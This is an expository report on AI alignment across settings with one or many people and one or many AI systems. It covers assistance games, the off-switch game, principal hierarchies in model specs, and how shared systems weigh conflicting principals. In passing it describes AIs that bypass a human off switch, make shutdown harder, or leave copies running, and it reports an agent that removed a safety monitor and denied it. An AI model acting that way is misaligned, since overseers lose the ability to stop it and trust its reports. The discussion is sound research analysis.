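# One or many people, one or many AI systems: the settings in which AI may have to be aligned

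## The four settings and the assumptions of the simplest one

AI alignment is the problem of getting artificial intelligence systems to behave as people want them to. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call it urgent because people are handing increasingly consequential tasks to AI agents. These agents work fast, at scale and largely out of sight, and they lack the social norms and institutions that make it reasonably safe to hand a task to another person. Most descriptions of the problem involve one person and one AI system, but many real cases involve several people, several systems, or both. A hospital's scheduling system has to work for nurses and managers who want different rotas; a programmer may run a dozen coding agents at once; two companies may each send an agent to negotiate the same contract. What alignment requires depends on the number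 of people and the number of AI systems, and if each number is either one or many, there are four settings.

A *principal* is a person or institution on whose behalf an AI system acts. The word comes from economics, where the principal is typically an employer and the "principal–agent problem" is how to design incentives for an employee who has purposes of his own. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that the analogy is limited. Unlike the employee, a machine on the paper's account goes wrong only because it lacks information about what the principal wants, which its designers could program in if they could write it down correctly. The simplest setting relies on this idealisation.

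*Delegation* is having an AI system do a task on one's behalf. It does not require perfect alignment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out, using investments as its example, that people routinely delegate to others whose values differ from theirs. The practical question is whether an AI is aligned enough for the task.

The four settings come from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction from AI. ARCHES deliberately classifies them as cases of delegation rather than alignment, because "delegation" only specifies who acts for whom and so keeps its meaning however many people and systems there are. With one person and one system, it is fairly clear what "aligned" means. With several people, it is much less clear what the system should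 be aligned with. With several systems, "aligned" could mean that each system advances the goals of its own principal or principals (*individual alignment*), or that the joint result of all the systems is good for the principals taken together, by some stated standard (*collective alignment*).

### One person, one AI

The worry about machines with the wrong objective predates the field of AI alignment. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook case in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

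One natural remedy is to let the machine watch a person and infer the goals behind the behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in it. The first, which is easy to fix, is that the robot may adopt the person's goals as its own, so that after watching someone fetch coffee every morning it tries to get coffee for itself. The second, which is harder to fix, is that the technique assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

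Their own proposal now usually goes by the name *assistance game*. It has two players, a human and a robot, in a world that is at any moment in some state $s$. A parameter $\theta$ stands for what the human wants. Play goes like this:

1. Chance draws a starting state and a value of $\theta$ from a distribution that both players know. Only the human sees $\theta$.
2. At each step both players observe the state and choose actions, $a^H$ and $a^R$, and each sees what the other did.
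3. Both receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, and the world moves to a new state.

Each player tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted. Although no rule requires it, the human teaches and the robot learns because they share a payoff that only the human knows.

A small example shows how the teaching works. A person wants some mix of paperclips and staples, where each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her.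 If she makes one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. So she gives up 0.02 on her turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92. At the ends of that range, 92 items of her favourite kind are worth as much to her as 51 of each.

The same thing happened in a larger simulation, in which a robot had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, demonstrations chosen to teach the robot did better on every measure than those by an expert who ignored the robot.

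*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies a version in which a human and a robot take turns on a block-building task, and only the human knows the target shape. After each of her moves, the robot updates its probabilities over the candidate shapes. The right update depends on her whole strategy, including the moves she would have made if she had wanted a different shape. She also has reason to care what the robot believes, because its beliefs guide its next move.

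Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a game can be turned into a planning problem for a single decision-maker who is uncertain about part of the world. This works because $\theta$ is the only private information, and it means the robot can choose well by tracking only the current state and its own beliefs about $\theta$. The planning problem is still difficult, and for years researchers handled only toy versions with fewer than twenty possible goals.

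Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, went much further. They had an assistant help someone build a house in an environment based on the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant could not see the plan, which was one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. An assistant trained with a standard learning algorithm built at most about 7 per cent of the house, even after tuning. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put a block were wrong, and it learned to leave the blocks alone. Their own method separates planning from predicting what the human will do next and what that is worth. A simulated human working alone finished about 71 per cent of the house with 200 block placements and removals. Working with the new assistant, it finished 80 per cent with 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and they rated it nearly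 as helpful as an expert human. In one run, the assistant built the walls too tall. When the player broke a single block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer this as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, then the main way of training chatbots. That method trains a system to produce answers people rate highly, so it can reward a system for fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person actually wants, so fooling her earns nothing. This advantage depends on having a good model of how people behave, since the assistant has to infer the person's goal from her actions.

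A shared payoff does not make cooperation easy, either. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated assistance game in which the person's wishes may change from round to round and she communicates only by acting. Each of her actions has to both earn reward and carry information, and the two players start without a common language. The paper gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a proven guarantee for this game. Over a long run, the pair earns on average at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, turn out to be the same, which few theorists expect. These are worst-case figures, and actual pairs may do much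 better.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, models how a human might stop the machine in the base case. A robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Take some made-up numbers. The robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting is worth 6, because a sensible human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. So the robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. In general, with $U$ for the value of the action, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

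$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}.$$

The first term is the good that the robot would forgo by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by going ahead. Both are positive as long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As the robot becomes certain either way, the advantage shrinks to zero.

The result also depends on the human being a decent judge. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1 in the example, and the robot would do better to ignore her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. I would not rely on the theorem for the safety of any actual system without knowing who holds the switch and how well she understands what the machine is about to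 do.

### What the base case takes for granted

These models are simple because they assume a single set of goals, described by the parameter $\theta$. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) attributes the appeal of the one-human, one-robot setting to this assumption. Because the two share a goal, the human's only incentive is to teach the robot well. If there is a second human with different preferences, no robot can match both people's preferences perfectly.

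The human also has no motive to misreport what she wants. The paperclip maker with $\theta$ at 0.49 acts as if she were indifferent, but she does so to lead the robot to the right answer, and misleading it about her real wishes would only leave her worse off. When a machine weighs several people's wishes against each other, each of them may gain by exaggerating.

There are no secrets between principals, since there is only one. A single authority can also stop the system. "The Off-Switch Game" models one human and lists a second among the complications left for later work.

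Finally, the model contains no other AI, only the human, the robot and an environment that responds to their actions with fixed probabilities. A second AI system that learns and plans would change how it responds.

Two more assumptions remain even if we add people or machines. One is that the human knows what she wants, at least well enough to act on it. The other is that the interests of people outside the game don't matter. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) objects to the second because an AI that faithfully pursues one user's goals may help a malicious user or harm third parties while still being aligned in the one-to-one sense.

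### The grid and its names

Critch and Krueger's classification has two rows and two columns. The labels in quotation marks are theirs.

| | One AI system | Many AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One principal** | One person, one AI ("single/single") | Many AIs serving one person ("single/multi") |
| **Many principals** | One AI serving many people ("multi/single") | Many AIs serving many people ("multi/multi") |

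The original labels are easy to misread. Critch and Krueger always count the humans first, on the grounds that humans come before AI "in history, and in importance", so their "single/multi" means one person with many AIs. But it is just as natural to count the AIs first, and then "single-to-many" means one system serving many people, which is their "multi/single", in the opposite corner of the table. To avoid this confusion, this report uses the plain names from here on.

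When one AI serves many people, the only assumption that still holds is that there is no other AI. The principals may want different things and may not be fully honest about what they want. They may have things to hide from one another, or need to discuss the system where it cannot listen. For example, a committee member who suspects that the system is misaligned will hesitate to propose a shutdown if the system might hear of it and make shutdown harder. The designers must also decide who has the authority to shut the system down. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems might need every overseer's consent before shutting down, while others might let any one overseer shut them down.

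When many AIs serve one person, there is still one set of goals and one person with the right to stop the systems, but each AI now operates alongside others. Badly coordinated systems may waste energy or pollute, while systems that coordinate unexpectedly well might acquire bargaining power against companies or states. Shutdown is also harder. If a system has just sent a copy of its code to another, it is unclear what shutting it down means. And stopping every system at once can be dangerous even where stopping any one of them is safe, just as a hospital can manage with one doctor out sick but not with all of them out on the same day.

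With many AIs serving many people, none of the five assumptions about numbers holds. A new difficulty is that people may need to understand machines that belong to somebody else. If Ana's system has to deal with Ben's, she has reason to want to know how his works, but he has reason to keep some of that private. Critch and Krueger think success in the simplest setting would soon produce the other settings. Their way of dividing up the field is not the only one.

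### Comprehension, instruction and control

Within each setting, Critch and Krueger consider three abilities that humans need. *Comprehension* is understanding how an AI system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is conveying to it what it should do. *Control* is keeping or regaining hold of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed.

They explain these with the example of a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice needs some idea of what Bob can do, and she has to explain her wishes in a way he understands. She also needs to be able to revoke his computer access or fire him if he starts behaving erratically. Critch and Krueger treat pulling a machine's plug separately from instructing it, although it could be called a kind of instruction, because its purpose is to override whatever the machine has received through the ordinary channels.

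Their survey describes 29 directions for research, which fall across the settings like this:

| Setting | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one AI | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Many AIs serving one person | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| One AI serving many people | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Many AIs serving many people | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Critch and Krueger file each direction under the earliest heading where it is useful, so the totals don't measure where the problems are. They expect work on the simpler settings to help with the more complicated ones. For example, research on making a system's reasoning transparent is in the top row, although it would help in every setting. Comprehension has only one entry under one AI serving many people for the same reason. Most tools that help one person understand a system will also help fifty, and the exception they found is the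 committee that needs privacy.

The zero is different because they could not identify concrete research to recommend for controlling many AIs that serve one person, beyond applying the one-machine methods to each machine in turn. They describe problems in this setting, including the two about shutdown above, but left identifying further research to others in the future.

### A shared computer

A small example can illustrate all four settings. Ana and Ben each have a job to run on a shared computer, and each job can be booked modestly or greedily. A greedy booking speeds up its owner's job and slows down the other person's, and if both bookings are greedy, the jobs interfere with each other. The table gives the payoffs, Ana's first.

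| | Ben's job modest | Ben's job greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's job modest** | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| **Ana's job greedy** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the base case, one AI sets both bookings and serves only Ana. It compares her four possible payoffs (6, 1, 9 and 3) and chooses a greedy booking for her job and a modest one for Ben's, which gives her 9 and Ben 1.

If the AI did not know Ana's payoffs at first, they would be playing an assistance game. Ana would have good reason to make her wishes clear, because the AI's only aim is to serve them. Only she can cancel the bookings, and no other system is competing for the machine.

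This AI is perfectly aligned by the standard of the base case. Two modest bookings would have given the two people a combined 12 points instead of 10, but the AI's task was not to maximise the total. Ben's payoff plays no part in the choice because Ben is not a principal. Ana's payoffs already include everything she cares about, so if she disliked seeing Ben's job run slowly, her payoff would have been lower than 9.

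## What counts as one principal and what counts as one AI system

The people and the AI in the shared-computer example were easy to count, but counting is harder in most deployments. For example, a family may share one account, or a coding assistant may start twenty copies of itself to finish a job. Where such cases belong in the grid depends on what counts as one principal and what counts as one system.

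### Couples and companies

Critch and Krueger count an institution as one principal if it is aligned and organised enough internally that an AI system can model it as a single human. They add that when and how to treat an institution this way is an open research question.

A group can be aligned without being organised, or the reverse. Married couples, for example, tend to have more shared goals than procedures. Suppose Maya and Tom have a heating assistant that learns from how they use the thermostat. Maya sets it to 18 degrees when she gets up, and Tom sets it to 21 when he comes home. An assistant that models them as a single human can easily fit this pattern to somebody who likes cool mornings and warm evenings. Its predictions may be right for months, but when Tom goes away for a week, it keeps heating the house to 21 every evening, which Maya never wanted. To count as one principal,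 a group must therefore have the same goals behind all its instructions, and it isn't enough that a single human could have given them.

The same couple may well be one principal for the grocery list, since they eat the same meals and neither minds what the other adds. If they separate and each asks an assistant for advice about the joint bank account, they are clearly two principals.

A company with a split board can still count as one principal. Suppose its directors vote five to four to sell a division. The vote turns their disagreement into one instruction, and an AI system that prepares the sale can treat it as the company's wish. This stops working if the chair and the chief executive send contradictory orders and each denies the other's authority, or if one of the four losing directors quietly asks the system to slow down the paperwork until a rival retires.

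Critch and Krueger describe a similar split among the creators of a powerful AI system. The partners may never have discussed how to use it, perhaps because they weren't confident they would succeed in building it. Once it works, the stakes are much higher and their opinions diverge. So a group that counts as one principal for routine decisions may count as several when it decides how to use the system.

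The rule is easier to apply using the four assumptions of the base case that concern the principal: there is one set of goals, nobody has a motive to mislead the system, principals keep no secrets from each other, and a single authority can stop the system. A group can count as one principal for a particular decision if all four roughly hold. Maya and Tom don't meet the first assumption on heating, because they have different goals. The board's vote gives it a common goal for the sale, but the director who wants a delay has a motive to mislead the system. It is still unclear how closely a group must meet these assumptions, since every organisation has some secrets and some people who disagree with its policy.

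### One person who changes her mind

A single person can also be hard to count. In the assistance game, the human's wishes $\theta$ are drawn at random once, at the start. If her wishes change during play, her earlier actions are misleading evidence about what she wants now. A modeller can let the wishes vary with time, so that the reward at step $t$ depends on $\theta_t$. But then someone has to decide which $\theta$ counts when an early one conflicts with a later one, which is a lot like deciding between two people. And if the robot's actions can affect her wishes and later wishes count, the robot can get more reward by changing her wishes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

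OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 version about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. In effect, OpenAI counts her as one principal and gives authority to the person she is now.

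Counting each person as one principal works less well for people who expect to change their minds. Suppose a gambler tells an assistant at noon not to help him bet tonight, whatever he says later, and at midnight he tells it to place a bet. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so on a literal reading the midnight instruction takes precedence. Counting him as two principals would give the noon one a say, but the assistant would then have to choose which version of him to obey, and that is a lot of power to give it. It seems better to keep counting him as one person and give him a way to bind himself, as gambling sites do when they let customers ban themselves.

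### The AI company, the business and the user

Many people use AI through a product that another business has built. Three parties then instruct the system: the company that trained the model, the business that built the product, and the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI divides authority among them. OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets boundaries, businesses (which OpenAI calls "developers") direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz compared the new Spec with the old one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", so the details of the 2025 version are still a reasonable guide.

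A fixed ranking can make three principals behave like one. Let $A$ be everything the model could do. OpenAI's rules narrow this to a smaller set $A_1$, the business's instructions narrow it further to $A_2$, and the model then does whatever in $A_2$ is best for the user:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A_2} u_{\text{user}}(a), \qquad A_2 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A.$$

A single person would make the same choice if she cared first about OpenAI's rules, then the business's instructions, and only then everything else. If each party gave complete instructions, the model would never have to weigh one party's wishes against another's.

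In practice, instructions have gaps. Suppose a travel agency tells its chatbot to sell the agency's own insurance for 40 euros, and a customer asks for the cheapest cover for her trip, which another insurer sells for 25. If the agency has told the chatbot not to discuss other insurers, that instruction ranks above the customer's request, and the chatbot can say that it can only discuss the agency's own policies. If the agency never mentioned other insurers, the ranking alone doesn't determine the answer. Under the 2025 rules, a higher instruction overrides a user's request that conflicts with its letter or its implied intent, so the chatbot has to guess what the agency would have wanted, as well as what the customer wants. A wrong guess could lose the agency a sale or lead the customer to pay 15 euros too much.

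OpenAI points out that users may be unaware of the business's messages to the model, and that businesses may be unaware of OpenAI's. When a business builds its own application on the model, the model can't tell whether there is a user separate from the business, so it may not know how many principals it has. Users also have a motive to pose as the business, because they would gain authority if the model believed them. OpenAI's defence is that the application labels each message with its sender's role, so a user can't gain authority just by claiming it.

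A ranking of principals gives little guidance on how to treat people who share a rank. The rule that a later instruction replaces an earlier one makes sense when one person changes her mind. But if Maya and Tom type into the same conversation, the rule treats two principals as one, and whoever typed last decides.

Even when the ranking makes it clear whose instruction takes priority, the parties may still want different things. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) treats conflict among principals as a separate source of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and unequal information. It uses "principal" more broadly, to include people whom a system merely affects. On this account, a system can work almost perfectly and be fully transparent while serving one group of principals at the expense of another. OpenAI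 limits this with some rules that no business can override, but otherwise generally gives businesses wide latitude, trusting that those which restrict their users too much will be less competitive. Competition gives some protection to a traveller who can choose another agency, but much less to a patient whose only hospital uses the chatbot.

Anthropic's comparable document, *Claude's Constitution*, describes the values and behaviour that the company intends for its Claude models, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The more a company relies on a model's judgement, the less a business or user can predict from a ranking whose wishes will prevail. The constitution is written for Anthropic's general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully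 fit it, so a business that switches to one of those can't assume that all of it still applies.

Models also do not always follow the published rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

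So the company, the business and the user can count as one principal on questions that a higher-ranking party has clearly decided, or that only one of them cares about. On other questions they count as several principals, and the ranking is one way to settle disputes between them.

### Where one AI system ends and another begins

Critch and Krueger use *operational separation* to decide what counts as one AI system. A unit counts as one system if its parts exchange information at high bandwidth with each other but at low bandwidth with other units, where bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry in a given time.

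A language model can pass far more information between its own layers than it can send to another model in text. If it represents each fragment of text internally as a list of 8,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, then each layer passes 128,000 bits per fragment to the next. If it instead writes a message to another model, choosing from a vocabulary of 100,000 fragments, each fragment carries at most about 17 bits, which is over 7,000 times less.

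We could always count a whole fleet of machines as one agent instead of many, and Critch and Krueger allow that both views may be useful in some situations. But calling the fleet one agent assumes that its machines coordinate. Suppose two delivery robots with the same owner arrive at the same door with the same parcel because neither knew the other's plan. If we call them one agent, that agent seems to have made a silly decision. In fact, each robot made a sensible decision given what it knew, and the fix is to get them to share their plans.

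Suppose a model starts ten copies of itself, gives each one part of a programming job, and gets a short written report from each an hour later. By the criterion these are eleven systems, even though they run the same model and work for the same person. One helper may detect a failing test while the others build on the broken code. If the first model could read and edit everything in the helpers' working memory as they worked, counting all eleven as one system would be more reasonable.

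For some purposes, it still makes sense to count a model and its helpers as one system. Mowshowitz notes a new instruction in the October 2026 Spec that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. If a user has told the model not to delete files, for example, it can't ask a helper to delete them. The model and its helpers are therefore treated as a unit for permissions, but not necessarily for shutdown, since shutting down the first model may leave ten helpers running.

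Starting a helper doesn't add a principal either. All the models still work for the programmer, and the first model only passes on her instructions. The 2025 Spec gives tool output no authority of its own, so if a helper's report comes back to the first model as tool output, the first model has no duty to obey any order in it.

Copies of one model that work for different people are also separate systems. Suppose a landlord and a tenant each have a copy negotiate the rent. Each copy has its own instructions and some information the other lacks, and the two communicate only by sending messages. But operational separation concerns only the flow of information, and two copies may make the same choice without exchanging any, because they are the same model. Two systems that count as separate may therefore be much less independent than two people. Experiments on this belong with the setting of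 many AIs serving many people.

### Separate service and shared decisions

A popular chatbot may hold millions of conversations at once. It is closer to millions of systems than to one if we count by operational separation, although it has one model and one company behind it and so looks like one AI serving many people. If nothing passes between the conversations, what one user types has no effect on the answer another user gets. Each conversation can then be a case of one person and one AI, at least where the business and OpenAI have no conflicting wishes of their own.

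The key distinction is whether the system makes one decision that binds everyone. The function $u_i$ measures how good an outcome is for person $i$. In *separate service*, each person gets her own outcome $x_i$, worth $u_i(x_i)$ to her, and the system can choose the best one for each person. In a *shared decision*, everyone gets the same outcome $x$, worth $u_i(x)$ to person $i$, and the system usually can't give everyone what they like best. If Maya wants 18 degrees and Tom wants 21, both can have what they want in separately heated rooms, but not with one thermostat for the whole house.

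In some intermediate cases, each person gets her own outcome, but its value to her also depends on what the others get. Suppose a thousand drivers ask a chatbot for a way around a traffic jam, each in a separate conversation, and it sends them all down the same side street. Each answer would have been good advice for one driver, but together they create a second jam. The value to driver $i$ is $u_i(x_1, \dots, x_n)$, which depends on all the answers. If the conversations are operationally separate, this is a case of many AIs serving many people, even though there is only one model. If a single planner knew about all the drivers and assigned the routes, it would be one AI serving many people.

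The same product can involve both separate service and shared decisions. Maya's conversation with a chatbot is separate from everyone else's, but before anyone typed anything, the company that trained the chatbot had made one decision for all users about how it would behave. Companies can make that decision less binding by letting people change the settings. As Constantin reports, most rules in the October 2026 Spec are defaults that users and developers can change, and OpenAI sets firm limits only where it thinks people need protection. A business can stop its users from changing a default, and no user can change a firm limit. Defaults still have a lot of influence, because many users will never change them.

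### A test for any deployment

The answers above depend on the decision in question more than on the product. To place a deployment in the grid:

1. Pick one decision that the system makes or helps to make.
2. List the people and institutions on whose behalf it acts in that decision. Leave out those it only affects.
3. Check whether each person gets a separate outcome that makes no difference to the others. If so, treat each person's case separately and answer the remaining questions for each.
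4. See whether the principals who are left can count as one. They can if they have one set of goals for this decision, no reason to mislead the system, no relevant secrets from one another and a single authority that can stop it. A ranking helps only where a higher-ranking party has clearly decided the question.
5. Count the AI systems involved in the decision. Parts that share information freely belong to one system, and parts that only exchange occasional messages are separate systems, even if they are copies of the same model.

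A hospital might use one AI system both to answer nurses' questions about their payslips and to draw up the rota. When a nurse asks why her pay went down in March, the answer affects no one else, so if the hospital is happy for her to have it, this is a case of one person and one AI. The rota is a single decision for the whole ward, and the nurses and managers want different things from it, so when the same system draws it up, it is one AI serving many people. If the hospital later gives each ward its own copy, and the copies bargain with each other over spare staff, the staffing decision becomes a case of many AIs serving many people.

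## One AI system serving many people

Suppose Ana and Ben own the shared computer together, and one AI books both their jobs. The four outcomes are the same as before: 6 points each if both bookings are modest, 3 each if both are greedy, and 9 for one person and 1 for the other if only one is greedy. Each person most wants the 9 points for themselves. No outcome is both people's first choice, so "does what its principals want" is no longer a complete definition of alignment.

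*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that engineering alone can't settle such a conflict, because someone has to decide whose interests come first. There are several ways to decide, and each gives "aligned" a different meaning.

### What "aligned" could mean

One option is to give each person a weight and have the AI maximise the weighted sum of their payoffs. Let Ana's weight be $w$ and Ben's $1-w$. Two modest bookings are worth 6 whatever $w$ is. A greedy booking for Ana alone is worth $9w + (1-w) = 1 + 8w$, which is more than 6 when $w$ is above 0.625. Similarly, Ben gets the greedy booking when $w$ is below 0.375. With equal weights, the AI makes two modest bookings and each person gets 6.

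An AI with $w=0.6$ and one with $w=0.65$ may both pursue their objectives flawlessly, yet one gives Ben 6 and the other gives him 1. So what "aligned" means depends on the choice of weights, and no test of the AI's competence can show which weight is right.

Equal weights also don't guarantee equal treatment, because two people's payoffs have no natural common unit. If someone recorded Ana's payoffs on a scale ten times as large, her wishes would be the same, but equal weights would give her the greedy booking, since 90 + 1 is more than 60 + 6.

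Instead of adding up payoffs, the AI could maximise the payoff of whoever does worst, which economists call the egalitarian criterion. The two rules agree here, but they would disagree if a new setting gave Ana 14 and Ben 4. Equal weights would favour the new setting, with a total of 18 instead of 12, while the egalitarian rule would keep both people at 6.

Pareto efficiency is a less demanding standard. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if no alternative is better for one person without being worse for another. This standard rules out two greedy bookings, since Ana and Ben both prefer two modest ones, but it allows the other three outcomes. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a machine that maximises one person's payoff regardless of the other's also meets the standard. Critch therefore treats efficiency as necessary but not sufficient, and adds that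 people will only agree to share a machine if each does at least as well as they would without an agreement.

If Ana and Ben each booked for themselves, both would book greedily and get 3, so Ben would not accept an arrangement that always gave him 1. Of the four outcomes, only booking both jobs modestly is efficient and acceptable to both people. Some lotteries also meet both conditions. If the AI gave Ana the greedy booking on a random 60 per cent of days and booked both jobs modestly on the rest, she would average 7.8 and Ben 3. No choice of weights would select a particular lottery of this kind, because at $w=0.625$ all such lotteries are equally good, and at any other weight the AI would not choose any of them.

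People who can't agree on weights may still agree on a procedure, such as a vote, a rota or an order of authority like OpenAI's. "Aligned" then means that the AI follows the procedure, which outsiders can check without measuring anyone's payoff. However, an AI can follow a procedure perfectly and still leave everyone worse off than they could have been. If Ana and Ben take turns instructing the AI, each will ask for a greedy booking on their own day. Each then averages 5, but would have averaged 6 if the AI had made two modest bookings every day.

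Procedures also leave some details undecided. Critch and Krueger suggest that an AI serving a committee could fill these in by predicting what the members would decide at a much longer meeting. They warn that a system with this ability may also make the committee's deliberations easier to manipulate.

Critch and Krueger avoid the choice by defining only misalignment. People disagree about what would be best for humanity, but nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad, and there may be many other outcomes that nearly everyone would consider worse than the status quo. So when Critch and Krueger discuss AI powerful enough to transform the Earth unstoppably, they call it misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment.

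People who disagree about almost everything else can share this standard, and it is well suited to catastrophes but much less useful for ordinary conflicts. An AI that crashed the shared computer and destroyed both jobs would be misaligned by a similar standard, but one that gave Ana 9 and Ben 1 every day would not be, because Ana likes that outcome. With more people, "nearly everyone" could also leave a small minority unprotected.

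Ana and Ben could combine the standards by ruling out outcomes that are inefficient or leave either of them with less than 3, then voting on the rest. For most shared systems, I expect a combination like this to work better than a single formula, because people are more likely to agree on limits and a procedure than on exact weights.

### When principals expect different things

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports fixed weights. It shows that if the principals have the same beliefs, a Pareto-efficient policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their payoffs. A *policy* is a rule for what the machine will do in every situation it may meet. Critch showed that fixed weights can fail when the principals' beliefs differ, and *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) developed the result.

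Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding today how the AI should book their jobs tomorrow. Ana thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of sunshine, and Ben thinks there is a 20 per cent chance. Each knows the other's view but keeps their own. The weather makes no difference to the jobs, but they could still tell the AI to give Ana the greedy booking if it is sunny and Ben the greedy booking if it isn't. Ana expects $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 1 = 7.4$ from this policy. Ben also expects 7.4, because he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it won't be sunny. Both therefore prefer this policy to a certain 6.

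No fixed weight on Ana produces this policy. A weight between 0.375 and 0.625 gives Ana and Ben 6 each in any weather, a higher weight never gives Ben more than 6, and a lower weight never gives Ana more than 6.

To see what does produce it, start with the fact that every Pareto-efficient policy maximises

$$w_A\,\mathbb{E}_A[u_A] + w_B\,\mathbb{E}_B[u_B]$$

for some starting weights $w_A$ and $w_B$. Here $\mathbb{E}_A[u_A]$ is Ana's expected payoff according to her own beliefs, and $\mathbb{E}_B[u_B]$ is Ben's according to his. (The proof relies on the machine being able to choose between policies at random.) Before the AI observes the weather $o$, Ana's expected payoff is an average over everything it might observe:

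$$\mathbb{E}_A[u_A] = \sum_o P_A(o)\,\mathbb{E}_A[u_A \mid o].$$

Ben's can be split up in the same way. Once the AI has observed a particular $o$, its action only affects the terms for that observation, so it should maximise

$$w_A P_A(o)\,\mathbb{E}_A[u_A \mid o] + w_B P_B(o)\,\mathbb{E}_B[u_B \mid o].$$

Each person's weight has now been multiplied by the probability that person gave to what actually happened. Rescaled so that the two weights add up to 1, Ana's new weight is

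$$w_A' = \frac{w_A P_A(o)}{w_A P_A(o) + w_B P_B(o)}.$$

If the weights start equal and the day is sunny, the products are $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for Ana and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ for Ben, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Ana's new weight is above 0.625, so she gets the greedy booking.

If Ana and Ben both repeat their own forecasts every day, each sunny day multiplies Ana's weight relative to Ben's by four. After five sunny days in a row, the ratio is 1,024 to 1 and Ben's wishes hardly matter. If their forecasts had been identical, the weights would never have changed, as in Harsanyi's case.

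Desai and colleagues describe this as settling a bet, and observed the same behaviour in a simple agent they built. The formula looks like Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, but it updates how much each person's wishes matter. Critch notes that the machine behaves as if it were unsure which of two worlds it was in. In one, Ana's beliefs are true and her wishes are the right ones to serve. In the other, the same holds for Ben. Critch calls this a fiction, but suggests that a person who reasoned this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

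Principals may have reason not to want such a machine. In Critch's own example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot's sensors will show a red tint, and Bob is 90 per cent sure they will show a green one. Each would rather bet the whole cake on the colour, which they expect to be worth 27, than take half. But the bet always produces a total value of 30, while halving the cake produces 40. Both expect to gain only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the sensors. The weather bet has the same defect, with a total of 10 points instead of 12.

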